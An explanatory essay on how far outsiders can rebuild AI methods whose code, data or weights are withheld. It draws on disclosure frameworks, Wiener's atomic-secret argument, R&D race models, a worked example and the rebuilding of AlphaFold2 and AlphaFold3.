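# Reconstructing withheld AI methods from descriptions of their results

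## What does a paper reveal when its method is withheld?

A paper announcing a machine-learning system describes only some of the many decisions that went into building it. Authors usually report what the system does, how well it scored and, in general terms, how it works. Many also release the code, the training data and the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run or adapt the model. Other authors deliberately withhold some of this. A withheld detail can be anything an outsider would need to repeat the result, from a whole dataset to the wording of one instruction.

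Researchers sometimes withhold a method because they fear misuse. In 2022, Ekins and three colleagues reported in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that software for finding medicines could also design molecules with high predicted toxicity. They left out details of the approach that the journal's reviewers had seen, but the public could still read what the group had done and that it had worked. How much such an omission slows anyone depends on how much a reader can work out from what was published.

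### The layers of disclosure

Authors can publish some parts of a result and withhold others. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), which analyzes when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders, lists these parts as basic results and insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools. The parts can be divided more finely, from a bare announcement of the result to the finished model.

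| Layer | What it contains | What the reader no longer has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| The achievement | A credible public demonstration that something works, also called an existence proof | Whether the goal is possible at all |
| The measurement | The test, the metric and the scores | What counts as success, and how far a rebuilt version still falls short |
| The general approach | The family of method, in a sentence or two | Which of many research directions to try |
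| The architecture or algorithm | The parts of the model and how they connect, or the procedure it follows | The design, though not how to turn it into working software |
| Pseudocode | A step-by-step statement of the algorithm that no computer can run as it stands | The order of the steps and what passes between them |
| Hyperparameters | Settings that developers choose and the model does not learn, such as the learning rate | Values that otherwise take repeated training runs to find |
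| Data | The examples used in training, with their selection and cleaning | What to collect, and the labour of collecting it |
| Prompts | The written instructions for a language model | The wording that gets a general-purpose model to do this particular job |
| Code | The runnable program | The many small choices that the prose passes over |
| Weights | The trained model | Training itself, with its cost |

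A reader who has the code and the weights can skip nearly every row above them, and prompts matter only when a language model carries out part of the method.

Research on reproducibility uses a coarser scale. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) adopts four levels from the computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen: authors share text alone, text with code, text with data, or all three. The lowest level, text alone, includes everything from a two-page announcement to a very long technical supplement. Even texts that were meant to be complete have gaps. Semmelrock and colleagues describe papers that underspecify the model or the training procedure, leave the metric undefined, or report only the best of many runs, and they note that the "code" authors share is sometimes only pseudocode or a skeleton. They cite figures showing that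 only about a third of researchers share data, and fewer share source code. Outsiders therefore already do much of their work from text, and they cannot always tell whether a missing setting was withheld deliberately or left out by mistake.

A recent commercial case gives an idea of how much the top two rows are worth alone. Isomorphic Labs' *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026) is a 27-page technical report from a drug-discovery company that Google DeepMind spun off. It gives benchmark results for predicting how proteins interact with potential drugs and with antibodies, but says very little about how to achieve them. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* reported outside scientists' reactions. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University noticed that the system did well on molecules very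 unlike its training data, which is the hard part of the problem, and inferred that the company had done something new. Diego del Alamo of the drug company Takeda, in a post on X, pointed to Isomorphic's efforts to get the industry's private structural data, and said that nobody outside knew how much the extra data contributed. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed a leading open-source rival, doubted that private data were essential, because his own team was still finding improvements using public data. From the scores, these experts could see where the system had advanced, but not whether to look for data or for a better algorithm, which are very different projects to fund.

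The layers also help different people. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a strong scientific insight most helps highly capable groups that had nearly reached it themselves. Code is especially useful to less capable groups, since a capable one could reverse engineer it from the paper. Weights matter most to anyone who cannot pay for training. If that is right, describing an approach in full and withholding only the code mainly slows less capable groups.

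### Three reasons, and three kinds of evidence

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps) can rebuild biological design tools. It names commercial interest and fear of misuse as two prominent reasons why developers keep implementation details private. Sometimes the details are missing only because the developers announced a result before publishing the full paper. DeepMind, for example, demonstrated its protein-structure predictor AlphaFold2 in late 2020 and published the method the next year.

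The motive for withholding a method makes little difference when measuring delay, because engineers lack the code whether a company lawyer or a biosecurity adviser withheld it. The lag is the time between the date the result became public and the date the first independent system of similar performance appeared, if anyone succeeded in building one.

The motive for withholding a method matters much more for conclusions about malicious actors, because it affects who tries to rebuild the system and how hard they try. A commercial secret attracts rivals with money, computing power, trained staff and a strong incentive to catch up. The time they take is a reasonable estimate of how fast a well-equipped group can rebuild the system, but it is probably too short for a small malicious group that has to rely on its own resources. It can also be too long, because commercial rivals want the best system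 in the world and a misuser might be content with much less. If an academic team rebuilds the system and publishes its version, the delay ends for everyone, including people who could never have rebuilt it themselves.

Pending publication distorts the record in a different way. Outsiders who expect the method within months have good reason to wait for it. Once it appears, nobody can measure how long outsiders need to reconstruct it, so a reconstruction that would have taken three years is missing from the record.

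Results withheld for fear of misuse seem the most relevant cases, but even they give only indirect evidence of what malicious groups could rebuild. The known rebuilders are mostly researchers, some of whom set out to show that the withholding was pointless, and a malicious group would be unlikely to announce its success or failure. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that what an attacker gains from a publication depends on whether he could have discovered the same thing unaided, and on what they call his absorption and application capacity: whether he reads and understands the research, and how much investment and complementary knowledge he needs beyond what is published. Publication most helps people who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. They warn against reasoning only from the most formidable adversary. A state may employ people who could do the research themselves, but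 many other wrongdoers have less AI talent and computing power, so the speed with which one famous laboratory copies another is a poor guide to how quickly they could do it.

### Repeating a result and matching it

In 2018, Gundersen defined reproducibility in AI research as the ability of an independent team to produce the same results using the same AI method, based on the original team's documentation. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) later examined this definition. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) subdivides reproducibility by what the second team can use. In dependent reproduction the team works with the original code and data, while in independent reproduction it implements the experiment afresh. When the original code is withheld, the second team can attempt only independent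 reproduction, which requires getting substantially the same result from newly written code.

Someone who wants to use a capability rather than check a scientific claim needs only a functional equivalent. This is a system that matches the original's performance by a method that may differ, and building one is considerably easier than reproducing the original method. An independent reproducer who lacks the learning rate or the exact network design has to recover it, or something very close, before claiming to have tested that method. The builder of a functional equivalent can use whatever works, including tools newer than the paper, so some of the withheld details may not matter at all.

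Muthupandiyan and colleagues used this weaker standard in their test. They gave each coding agent the training data and either a paper's abstract or the whole manuscript with its supplement, and let it choose any architecture. They scored the new tool's performance as a percentage of the published tool's score on the same metric, regardless of how closely the new code resembled the old.

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, a 2023 paper in *Nature*, illustrates the difference between the two standards. It describes Coscientist, a system that uses the language model GPT-4 to plan and carry out chemical experiments. The paper cites safety concerns and promises full release of data, code and prompts only after the United States has developed regulations for AI in science. In the next sentence, it states that others can reproduce the outcomes with agent-building frameworks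 already under active development. It also supplies a simpler implementation, but warns that this may not give the same results. The paper therefore withholds what an independent reproduction would draw on, while telling readers where to look for a functional equivalent. That may have been a fair compromise between caution and scientific duty, but if the outcomes could be reproduced as it claimed, the omission probably would not have delayed a competent misuser for long.

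Whether two tools count as equivalent depends on the metric. Muthupandiyan and colleagues scored selected functions of each tool, using one main metric for each, and a system can match a published score while doing badly at things the metric leaves out. A tool might equal the original on a benchmark and still be useless for a harmful purpose, or fall well below the benchmark and be good enough for one. Published lags measure the time to reach a scientific standard, and nobody has set out the standard that a given misuser would need.

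### Dangerous details and dangerous ideas

Withholding the lower rows of the table makes sense if the danger is in them. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) distinguishes dangerous data from dangerous ideas. In a data hazard, specific data create a risk if they spread, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. In an idea hazard, a general idea creates a risk if it spreads, "even without a data-rich detailed specification". Bostrom writes that the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb "may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer requires".

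The hazard in an AI result can lie in an artifact or in an idea. The weights of a dangerous model are much like a pathogen sequence, because anyone who has them has the hazard itself, and withholding them removes that hazard until someone trains another such model. The observation that a drug-design model can also design poisons is an idea. Ekins and his colleagues published to warn people of it, which they could not do without revealing it, but they could still withhold the details. Ekins recalled on a slide about the episode that the editor and reviewers cut more detail even after he and his colleagues had censored themselves.

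How much protection that gives depends on whether the reader is what Bostrom calls "suitably prepared". Filling in the details is tedious for a reader who already has the skills, but it may be most of the problem for one who does not. Bostrom also notes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable and put more effort into it. A statement in a paper that certain details were omitted for safety reveals such an attempt.

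### Useful time, or a nuisance to honest readers

Supporters of withholding methods say that it gains useful time. Shevlane and Dafoe expect low-capability attackers to find a publication harder to apply if it comes without code or practical tools. They concede that low-capability defenders will too, and that publication often prompts further work that makes the research easier to apply. The extra time is useful if somebody uses it to fix the problem. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how researchers found that proteins redesigned by AI could get past the screening software of companies that make DNA to order. The researchers worked on the problem confidentially with partners for ten months, and delayed public disclosure until the companies had widely adopted a fix.

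Critics reply that omission mainly inconveniences honest readers, because anyone able to exploit the result can fill in what is missing. For example, Shevlane and Dafoe report that two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2, a language model whose weights OpenAI had at first withheld. Missing details can still hinder honest readers. According to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the journal *Science* rejected the first manuscript from the Microsoft project because it described the study too vaguely for others to reproduce.

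The advisers whom Microsoft consulted about publication were divided in the same way, some favoring full transparency and others restraint. *Science* eventually published the paper in October 2025 under a compromise in which a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds the data and code in tiers according to hazard. Researchers who want them must state their identity, affiliation and intended use. An expert committee reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement before receiving anything. This spares honest readers much of the inconvenience, but it doesn't address the critics' other claim. As Muthupandiyan and colleagues point out, outsiders undermine any scheme for controlling access to a closed tool if they can easily reverse engineer it from a limited description.

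Both camps can accept that a skilled and determined group will eventually reconstruct the method. They disagree about how long that takes, and about whether less skilled groups would ever succeed without the missing pieces. A six-month delay is valuable when defenders have a fix to install in that time, as the DNA-synthesis companies did, but much less useful when nobody knows what the fix would be.

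## How much does the bare news of success tell a rival?

If researchers published only what their AI system had achieved, the top row of the table above, rivals would still learn that the goal can be reached. The best-known argument that this gives away a great deal concerns the atomic bomb. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made it in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of his book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954).

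### Wiener's argument

Wiener compared scientists to codebreakers. The most important thing a codebreaker can know about a message is that it isn't gibberish, so senders sometimes mix in strings of meaningless characters. Scientists trying to decode nature can also waste years on a problem that has no solution. Wiener wrote that "the largest single item of information" that could be made public about atomic explosives was that they exist. He argued that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer approaches it with a different attitude and is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer".

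He concluded that the one secret the United States might have kept was that a bomb could be built, and that it had given this secret to everyone. He expected others to succeed within a few years, anywhere in the world, because able scientists and good laboratories were so widespread. He didn't explain how to measure the distance to an answer and gave no data for the fifty per cent, so it's best read as a figure of speech.

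In Wiener's own wartime experience, three unrelated military projects needed the same type of integral equation, but secrecy kept each from learning of the others' work. He thought this delayed the work by six months to a year, and probably considerably more. But the projects lacked both the news that a solution existed and the solution itself, so we can't tell from this case how much time the news alone would have saved.

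Thorfin Hogness, a chemist who had directed a division of the wartime bomb project, made a similar argument in the University of Chicago Magazine about three months after Hiroshima. He wrote that the greatest atomic secret was that the bomb works, and that this secret was already out. He recalled that some of the project's scientists had wanted never to explode a bomb, even in a test, so that other countries would assume the project had failed and not try it themselves. Their opponents replied that the secret would leak anyway, and that the government had two billion dollars to account for. Hogness also thought that Germany might have made a hundred times the effort it did if its government had trusted its scientists and feared an enemy bomb.

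Wiener and Hogness disagreed about what a rival still had to do after the news. Wiener mocked the American belief in a national "know-how" that others lacked. Hogness thought know-how and industrial capacity were most of what remained, and that another country might not get its bomb a day sooner even if the United States handed over all the basic science. If he was right, "halfway" overstates how far the news takes a rival, because a country that knows the bomb works still has nearly all of the engineering ahead of it.

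The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, which fits Wiener's forecast of a few years, but its programme had much more than the bare news to work from. It had spies inside the American project, and the American government had published an official account, the Smyth report, which Hogness described as outlining the road to be followed.

### Funding, attention and persistence

News of a success can affect a rival in three ways. It can persuade whoever controls the money that an attempt is worth funding, draw researchers to a problem they had never considered, and keep them working through failures that would otherwise have made them stop. The news doesn't reveal any part of the method, so it helps most when what the rival lacked was money, attention or patience.

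In *The Assayer* (1623), Galileo Galilei answered a critic who belittled his part in the invention of the telescope. Galileo had heard in Venice that a Fleming had made a glass through which distant objects looked as distinct as near ones. He went home to Padua and, by his own account, solved the problem the first night. Some people, he wrote, would say that it helped him to know the goal was a real one. He granted that the news gave him the will to think about the problem, and that he might never have done so without it, but denied that it made the invention any easier. He invited anyone who disagreed to study reports of ancient marvels, such as the flying dove of Archytas and the burning mirror of Archimedes, and then build them.

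Galileo's account of his reasoning partly undermines this reply. He argued that a single lens must be convex, concave or bounded by parallel surfaces. The concave lens makes things smaller, the convex one enlarges but blurs them, and the parallel one does nothing, alone or in combination. That left a convex lens together with a concave one. Eliminating the alternatives supports the last candidate only if some arrangement works, and Galileo knew from the news that one did. He also knew from the report that the device was a glass, which ruled out almost everything else he might have tried. And because he was defending his claim to credit, he had a motive to play down the help he had received.

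### A rival's success as evidence

Economists have studied the same effect in models of firms that race to invent something without knowing how hard it is. The important quantity is the hazard rate, which is the chance of a breakthrough per unit of time. In the simplest version the rate is λ if the invention is feasible and zero if it isn't, and a firm begins with some probability p that it is feasible. If the firm works for a time t without success, Bayes's rule lowers that probability to

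p·e^(−λt) / (p·e^(−λt) + 1 − p).

If a firm starts at even odds that a breakthrough is feasible and works without success for as long as one would take on average, it should lower its estimate to 27 per cent. After twice as long, it should lower it to 12 per cent. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning*, show that firms uncertain about the ease of an innovation become more pessimistic as time passes without success, reduce their spending, and may leave the race. How fast beliefs change depends on the number of firms, presumably because each firm also learns from the others' failures. A working paper by Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) adds a lag between an investment and its outcome, so agents must decide whether to invest more before they know whether their latest attempts failed.

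A rival's success reverses this decline. In the simple version above, it immediately raises the probability of feasibility to 1. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi 1991) studies a firm that sees its rival succeed at an intermediate stage of a project. The rival's lead makes the firm less likely to win, but the success may also be a sign that the project is easier than the firm had feared. Choi describes this second reaction as "If you can do that, why not me?" Either effect can be larger. Choi says earlier models ignored the encouraging one, and he offers his own model as a possible explanation of why firms sometimes shelve their innovations.

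These models describe commercial competition, and their conclusions change when the second party is a malicious group. In Choi's model, the bad news for a firm is that it has fallen behind in a race. A group that wants to use a dangerous capability usually doesn't need to have it first, so someone else's success is only encouraging.

The encouragement also depends on the successful firm disclosing its success. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) disputes the view, which it attributes to Choi among others, that one firm's intermediate success always benefits its rival. In its model, research has two stages, and the first may be impossible. A firm that completes the first stage can either conceal its success or disclose it, which lets both firms start the second. Firms can also quit at any time. Late in the competition, one firm's invention then has no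 effect on its rival's payoff or incentives. The paper suggests that when success is crucial but uncertain, an authority such as a defence ministry might consider assigning the work privately to one firm. Unlike a firm that conceals its success, authors who announce a result but omit the details have already revealed that the result is feasible.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people persist longer when they think a solution is likely. In *Giving up problem solving*, Payne and Duggan used water-jar puzzles, in which the solver measures out a quantity using jars of fixed sizes. They told participants accurately how likely a puzzle was to be solvable, then gave them unsolvable ones. Across three experiments, people spent longer trying when the stated likelihood was higher. Since the puzzles had no solution, the experiments measured only persistence and couldn't show whether persisting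 would have helped. A laboratory puzzle is also very different from a research programme with a budget.

An announcement can instead give rivals a reason to wait if the method is due to follow. In *On the prospect of knowing*, Risko, Huh and colleagues (2017) gave university students anagrams with several solutions. Some of the students knew that they would receive the answers once they gave up. Across four experiments, the researchers found that expecting the answers can reduce persistence. Outsiders who expected the AlphaFold2 paper were in a similar position. Authors who make clear that they will never publish the details remove this reason to wait.

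### A worked example

As an illustration, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, suppose a group has a list of K = 20 approaches to a problem. At most one works, and the group thinks the probability that one does is q = 0.1. It has no reason to prefer one approach to another. Each trial costs 1, and success pays 50.

The first trial succeeds with probability 0.1/20, or 0.005, so its expected return is 0.25 against a cost of 1. Committing to the whole list is no better, because the group would earn 5 on average and spend about 19. The group therefore never starts. If somebody else then announces a success, q rises to 1 and the expected return of the first trial rises to 2.5. The search now takes (K+1)/2 = 10.5 trials on average, so the group can expect to spend 10.5 to earn 50, although it has learned nothing about the method.

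Now suppose the announcement also includes a hint, such as the general family of method, that leaves only 4 candidates. The average search then falls to 2.5 trials.

Information theory measures both the news and the hint in bits, so the two can be compared. Learning that something with probability p is true conveys log₂(1/p) bits. Before the announcement, each approach had a 1 in 200 chance of being the answer, so identifying the right one takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. The news supplies 3.3 of these and the hint 2.3, which leaves 2 bits for choosing among the last four approaches.

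The news therefore supplies 43 per cent of the information the group needs, which is close to Wiener's half. But the agreement depends on the choice of q. If the group had put the chance of success at 1 in 2, the news would have supplied only 1 bit out of 5.3, and at 1 in 100 it would have supplied 6.6 out of 11. Wiener's fraction is plausible for results that informed people had thought unlikely, but much too high for results they expected.

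All of this assumes that the right approach works the first time the group tries it. In machine learning it often doesn't, because a good design with a bad learning rate can fail so completely that it looks like a bad design. Let f be the probability that bad settings make the right approach fail on a given trial. Suppose that the group tries every approach once, and then goes through the list again with new settings if nothing has worked. Each false failure of the right approach costs it another K trials, and on average there are f/(1−f) such failures before the approach works. The expected number of trials is therefore

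(K+1)/2 + Kf/(1−f).

For K = 4 and f = 0.8, this is 2.5 + 16 = 18.5 trials. Even with the news and the hint, the group needs more trials than one that has only the news but can rely on its settings.

| What the group has | Approaches left | Expected return of first trial (cost 1) | Average trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 20 | 0.25 | It never starts |
| The news | 20 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
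| The news and the hint | 4 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| The news and the hint, with unreliable settings (f = 0.8) | 4 | 2.5 | 18.5 |
| The news alone, with unreliable settings (f = 0.8) | 20 | 0.5 | 90.5, so it never starts |

In the last row, the group is certain that the goal is possible, but the search would cost more than reaching the goal is worth. Withholding details without which the right idea appears to fail can therefore restore much, and sometimes all, of the delay that the announcement removed.

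Because of false failures, belief in the announcement also affects how long a group keeps trying. Suppose a second group has the same 4 candidates and the same unreliable settings, but only half believes the announcement. Its first trial has an expected return of 1.25, so it begins. Each round of failures lowers its confidence, and after three rounds, or 12 trials, continuing is no longer worthwhile. If the right approach is on its list, the group has a 51 per cent chance (0.8³) of missing it before giving up. The group that is certain of the announcement keeps going because it can attribute all 12 failures to bad settings.

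The example is unrealistic in several ways, most of which make the search look harder than it would be. Researchers first try the approaches they think are promising. Trials seldom succeed or fail outright, and a group that can compare its partial results with a published score can tell when it is getting closer. More than one approach may also work. If 3 of the 20 do, the average search with reliable settings falls from 10.5 trials to 5.25, which matters for a misuser who would accept a functional equivalent. Galileo's own list included a second answer that he passed over, since two convex lenses also make a telescope, although the image is upside down.

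The numbers also measure work, not time. Twenty groups that each tried one approach could finish in the time of a single trial, and if the successful group published its method, the other nineteen would have it too. But no group starts with a complete list of approaches, so one could test everything on its list and still fail. A small group may also run out of money long before it reaches the average number of trials.

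### When the news is worth little

A rival may not believe the announcement. Galileo seems to have wanted confirmation before he put much effort into the telescope. In his 1610 account, quoted in the Edward Worth Library's *Galileo and the Telescope*, he says that a letter from Paris confirmed the report and caused him to apply himself "wholeheartedly". But a rival doesn't need to be convinced before he starts. In the example with 20 approaches and reliable settings, a search is worth beginning once q is above about 0.34. An announcement ten times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false would raise q from 0.1 to 0.53. Doubt matters more once trials start failing and the rival has to decide whether his settings are wrong or the claim is false.

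If the claim is false, a rival who believes it may be worse off than one who never heard it. *When to Keep Trying and When to Let Go*, which develops a rational model of quitting, notes that people can waste time and resources by persisting too long with an insoluble problem. A false claim of success works like the meaningless characters that Wiener's message-senders mixed in with their real messages.

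The news is also worth little if too many approaches remain possible. If the example had 100 approaches and settings that always worked, the search would take 50.5 trials on average and cost slightly more than the prize, even though the group knew that one approach worked. Galileo's challenge to build the dove of Archytas illustrates this, though the report of the dove is also doubtful. A reader who hears only that a mechanical dove once flew learns almost nothing about where to begin, whereas Galileo knew that the telescope involved lenses. Isomorphic Labs' report falls between these two cases, because experts could tell from it where the system had advanced but not how.

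Rivals may also have expected the result. A group that put the chance of success at 90 per cent would get only 0.15 bits from the news, and it would have begun its search long before. Isomorphic's competitors were roughly in this position, as they already believed that better predictions were possible.

For a dangerous result, though, experts' expectations may be the wrong ones to consider. An announcement that doesn't surprise specialists could still do much to draw a capable person in a neighboring field to a problem they had never thought about. That person would probably have more approaches to try and less reliable settings to start from than a specialist, so withholding the details would hinder them more.

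## How were AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3 rebuilt without their code?

The worked example above used invented values for the size of the hint and the reliability of the settings, but two of DeepMind's protein-structure predictors allow a real comparison. Outsiders began rebuilding AlphaFold2 with little more than a conference talk, while for AlphaFold3 they had a full paper with pseudocode. DeepMind withheld AlphaFold2 because it hadn't yet published the method, and AlphaFold3 because it had commercial plans for it, and fear of misuse wasn't the main reason in either case.

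### Protein structure prediction and the CASP contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The order of the amino acids is easy to find, but working out the shape by experiment can take months or years, as Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* explains, so biologists have long tried to compute it from the sequence. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years since 1994, tests their methods. According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, entrants predict structures from sequences while other groups determine them by experiment, and independent assessors then judge the predictions. CASP's main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how much of the chain a prediction places close to its true position.

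DeepMind entered AlphaFold2 in the fourteenth round, CASP14, at the end of 2020. AlphaFold2 scored above 90 on about 70 per cent of the targets, a level that *Where to From Here?* equates with experimental accuracy or better. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives its summed score from the CASP14 website as 244.0, compared with 92.1 for the runner-up, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington.

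### From a talk to RoseTTAFold

DeepMind outlined its method at the conference in a 30-minute talk, and the conference book contained a three-page abstract. The company gave no indication of when other scientists would get the system, so they had less reason to wait than if it had named a date. Baker's group started building its own. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a three-track neural network*, list five advances that DeepMind had described:

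1. The network starts from raw alignments. A multiple sequence alignment is a grid that lines up a protein's sequence with the sequences of related proteins. If two positions tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein. Earlier systems reduced the grid to summary statistics and gave the network only those.
2. Attention replaces convolution. A convolution combines each point of a map with its near neighbours, while attention lets the network relate any part of the chain to any other. That suits proteins, because amino acids far apart in the chain often end up side by side.
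3. The network has two tracks. One holds information about the sequence and the other a map of the distances between pairs of amino acids, and each repeatedly updates the other.
4. A component called an SE(3)-equivariant Transformer adjusts the positions of the atoms directly, where earlier systems refined only the distance map. SE(3) is the mathematical name for the set of rotations and shifts in three-dimensional space. A network f is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every such movement g. Turning the input then simply turns the output, and the network needn't learn each orientation separately.
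5. Training is end-to-end. The developers measure the error in the final three-dimensional structure and use it to adjust every parameter in the network, all the way back to the input sequence. In the Baker group's previous system, the network predicted distances and angles, and separate software then folded the chain to fit them.

This is a much larger hint than the general family of method, because it includes the main parts and roughly the order in which they work, though not how to connect them. Baek and colleagues say that without a published method, they tried many different ways to pass information between parts of the network.

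Baek and colleagues first built a two-track network. On the CASP14 proteins, it did considerably better than trRosetta, their laboratory's earlier system, which had been the next-best method after AlphaFold2 in the contest. They then went beyond what they had heard about AlphaFold2. As they understood it, AlphaFold2 worked on three-dimensional coordinates only after it had finished with the sequence and the distance map. They added a third track for coordinates, which exchanged information with the other two throughout. This three-track system, which they called RoseTTAFold, did better than a two-track version with identical training data and otherwise similar components.

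The group made another departure because it lacked the computer memory to train the network on large proteins whole. It instead used pairs of fragments totalling 260 amino acids and averaged the predictions. This was more accurate than predicting the whole structure at once. Baek and colleagues suspected that using fragments helped the network select the most relevant related sequences for each region.

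Baker's group also built the last stage in two ways. One version followed DeepMind's fifth advance and was trained end to end to produce coordinates. The other passed the network's predicted distances and orientations to PyRosetta, an existing modelling program, and was more accurate. The best version of RoseTTAFold therefore omitted one of the five advances and included a track that AlphaFold2 didn't have. It was close to a functional equivalent of AlphaFold2, and the group had not attempted an independent reproduction.

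### How close RoseTTAFold came

On the CASP14 proteins, RoseTTAFold clearly beat every group's entry except DeepMind's. These proteins were no longer a blind test, so RoseTTAFold's developers also entered it in CAMEO, a continuous public evaluation that tests prediction servers on structures as experimenters submit them to the Protein Data Bank. Between 15 May and 19 June 2021, RoseTTAFold beat all the other servers on 69 targets of medium or high difficulty. Scientists outside DeepMind couldn't yet run AlphaFold2, so this result shows only that RoseTTAFold was the best of the servers tested.

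Baek and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the remaining gap. Their hardware limited the size of the networks they could try. DeepMind may have used a better architecture or a better loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce). It may also have got better predictions by running its network for longer, since it reported using several graphics processors for days on a single prediction. RoseTTAFold took about an hour and a half to search for related sequences, and its end-to-end version then took about ten minutes on one gaming graphics card for a protein of fewer than 400 amino acids.

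The group partly tested the last explanation by feeding predictions back into the network and sampling different subsets of the related sequences. Some of the resulting structures were more accurate, but the software that estimated accuracy couldn't reliably identify them. Only the second explanation concerns anything DeepMind had withheld, so a group with the complete method but the same hardware might also have fallen short.

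RoseTTAFold was somewhat less accurate than AlphaFold2 on the benchmark, but the gap mattered less in practice. Baek and colleagues took four sets of X-ray data that crystallographers had been unable to interpret using known structures. Unlike trRosetta's, RoseTTAFold's predictions were accurate enough to solve all four.

GeekWire reported that the group had posted its paper as a preprint in June 2021, about six months after the talk. On 15 July, *Science* published the paper, *Nature* published DeepMind's own account, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), and DeepMind released its code. The lag was about six months if a system "approaching" AlphaFold2's accuracy counts as similar. If it doesn't, the lag is unknown, because DeepMind's paper appeared before the group had matched AlphaFold2's accuracy.

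The Institute for Protein Design (2021), which Baker directs, put RoseTTAFold's code online and ran a public server. Users submitted more than 4,500 proteins to the server in about a month.

### Baker's head start

Baker told *Science*, as quoted by GeekWire, that the work was "really based on their advances". But few other groups could have used the talk so well, because his laboratory had already made substantial progress. *Tertiary structure (TS) prediction and refinement from Baker groups*, the laboratory's CASP14 slides by Anishchenko, Baek and colleagues, reports that a server left unchanged since the previous contest averaged a GDT_TS of 44.7, while the new server, built on trRosetta, averaged 59.8. Entries that added more sequences and human judgment reached nearly 67.

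The same slides describe software for estimating the errors in a predicted structure and for refining it, so the group could replace the central network and keep much of the surrounding software. It also had public training data and could use the CASP14 results to measure how far each attempt fell short of AlphaFold2.

Baker's group took six months, but it was a world-class laboratory that had placed second in the same contest, and the problem had public data and a public test. A malicious group would probably lack most of these advantages. Even a well-funded group new to the field would presumably have needed longer. The talk may also have saved Baker's group less time than the dates suggest, since the group would have kept improving trRosetta anyway.

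### What the 2021 release still lacked

DeepMind's release in July 2021 let anyone run AlphaFold2, but not retrain it. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* notes that DeepMind didn't include the code for its complex training procedure or the data required. This mattered to anyone who wanted to train a variant from scratch or study what the network learned and when, but not to biologists who only wanted predictions.

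Mohammed AlQuraishi co-founded the OpenFold project in 2021 to supply the missing parts of AlphaFold2. The team wrote its own training code from the published description. Reproducing the training data was more expensive. DeepMind had used only public sequences and structures, but it had not released the alignments it made from the sequences.

Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2023) describe in *OpenProteinSet* how the team recreated the alignments. A single high-quality alignment can take several hours to compute, and they needed alignments for 140,000 protein chains of known structure. They also computed 16 million more for clusters of related sequences, then filtered these down to about 270,000 to match a set that DeepMind had used. The whole collection took more than four million hours of computation on donated machines. Understanding AI reports that many other groups avoided this work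 by adjusting AlphaFold2's released weights instead of retraining the system.

OpenFold didn't reproduce AlphaFold2 entirely independently. AlphaFold2's training included self-distillation, in which a partly trained model predicts structures for proteins whose shapes nobody has determined, and those predictions become training data. Ahdritz and colleagues considered it too expensive to train a first model just to make these predictions, so they used DeepMind's weights.

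Once the data was ready, the team trained OpenFold on 44 high-end graphics processors. On 90 protein domains from the next CASP contest, OpenFold scored an average of 73.8 and AlphaFold2 scored 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error. OpenFold matched or beat AlphaFold2 on half of the domains. The team announced OpenFold's release on 22 June 2022, eleven months after DeepMind published the method.

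AlQuraishi told Understanding AI that his team largely succeeded with its first training run. Ahdritz and colleagues also started training 15 times from different random starting points, stopped each run early, and found little variation in accuracy. The chance of a false failure, as described in the earlier worked example, was low. But the team was using settings from DeepMind's paper, whereas Baker's group had to find its own, so we can't infer from these runs how the design behaves with the wrong settings.

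### AlphaFold3: pseudocode in place of code

AlphaFold3 extends structure prediction from proteins to their complexes with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, its sister company. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, by Abramson, Adler and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. The paper supplied pseudocode, network diagrams, and tables of input features and hyperparameters, but no code or weights.

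Other scientists could use AlphaFold3 only through a website. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers* reports that the site allowed ten requests a day (later twenty), barred commercial use, and accepted only a fixed list of small molecules, so a chemist couldn't enter a new drug candidate. Roland Dunbrack, one of the AlphaFold3 paper's reviewers, repeatedly asked for the code during the review but never received it.

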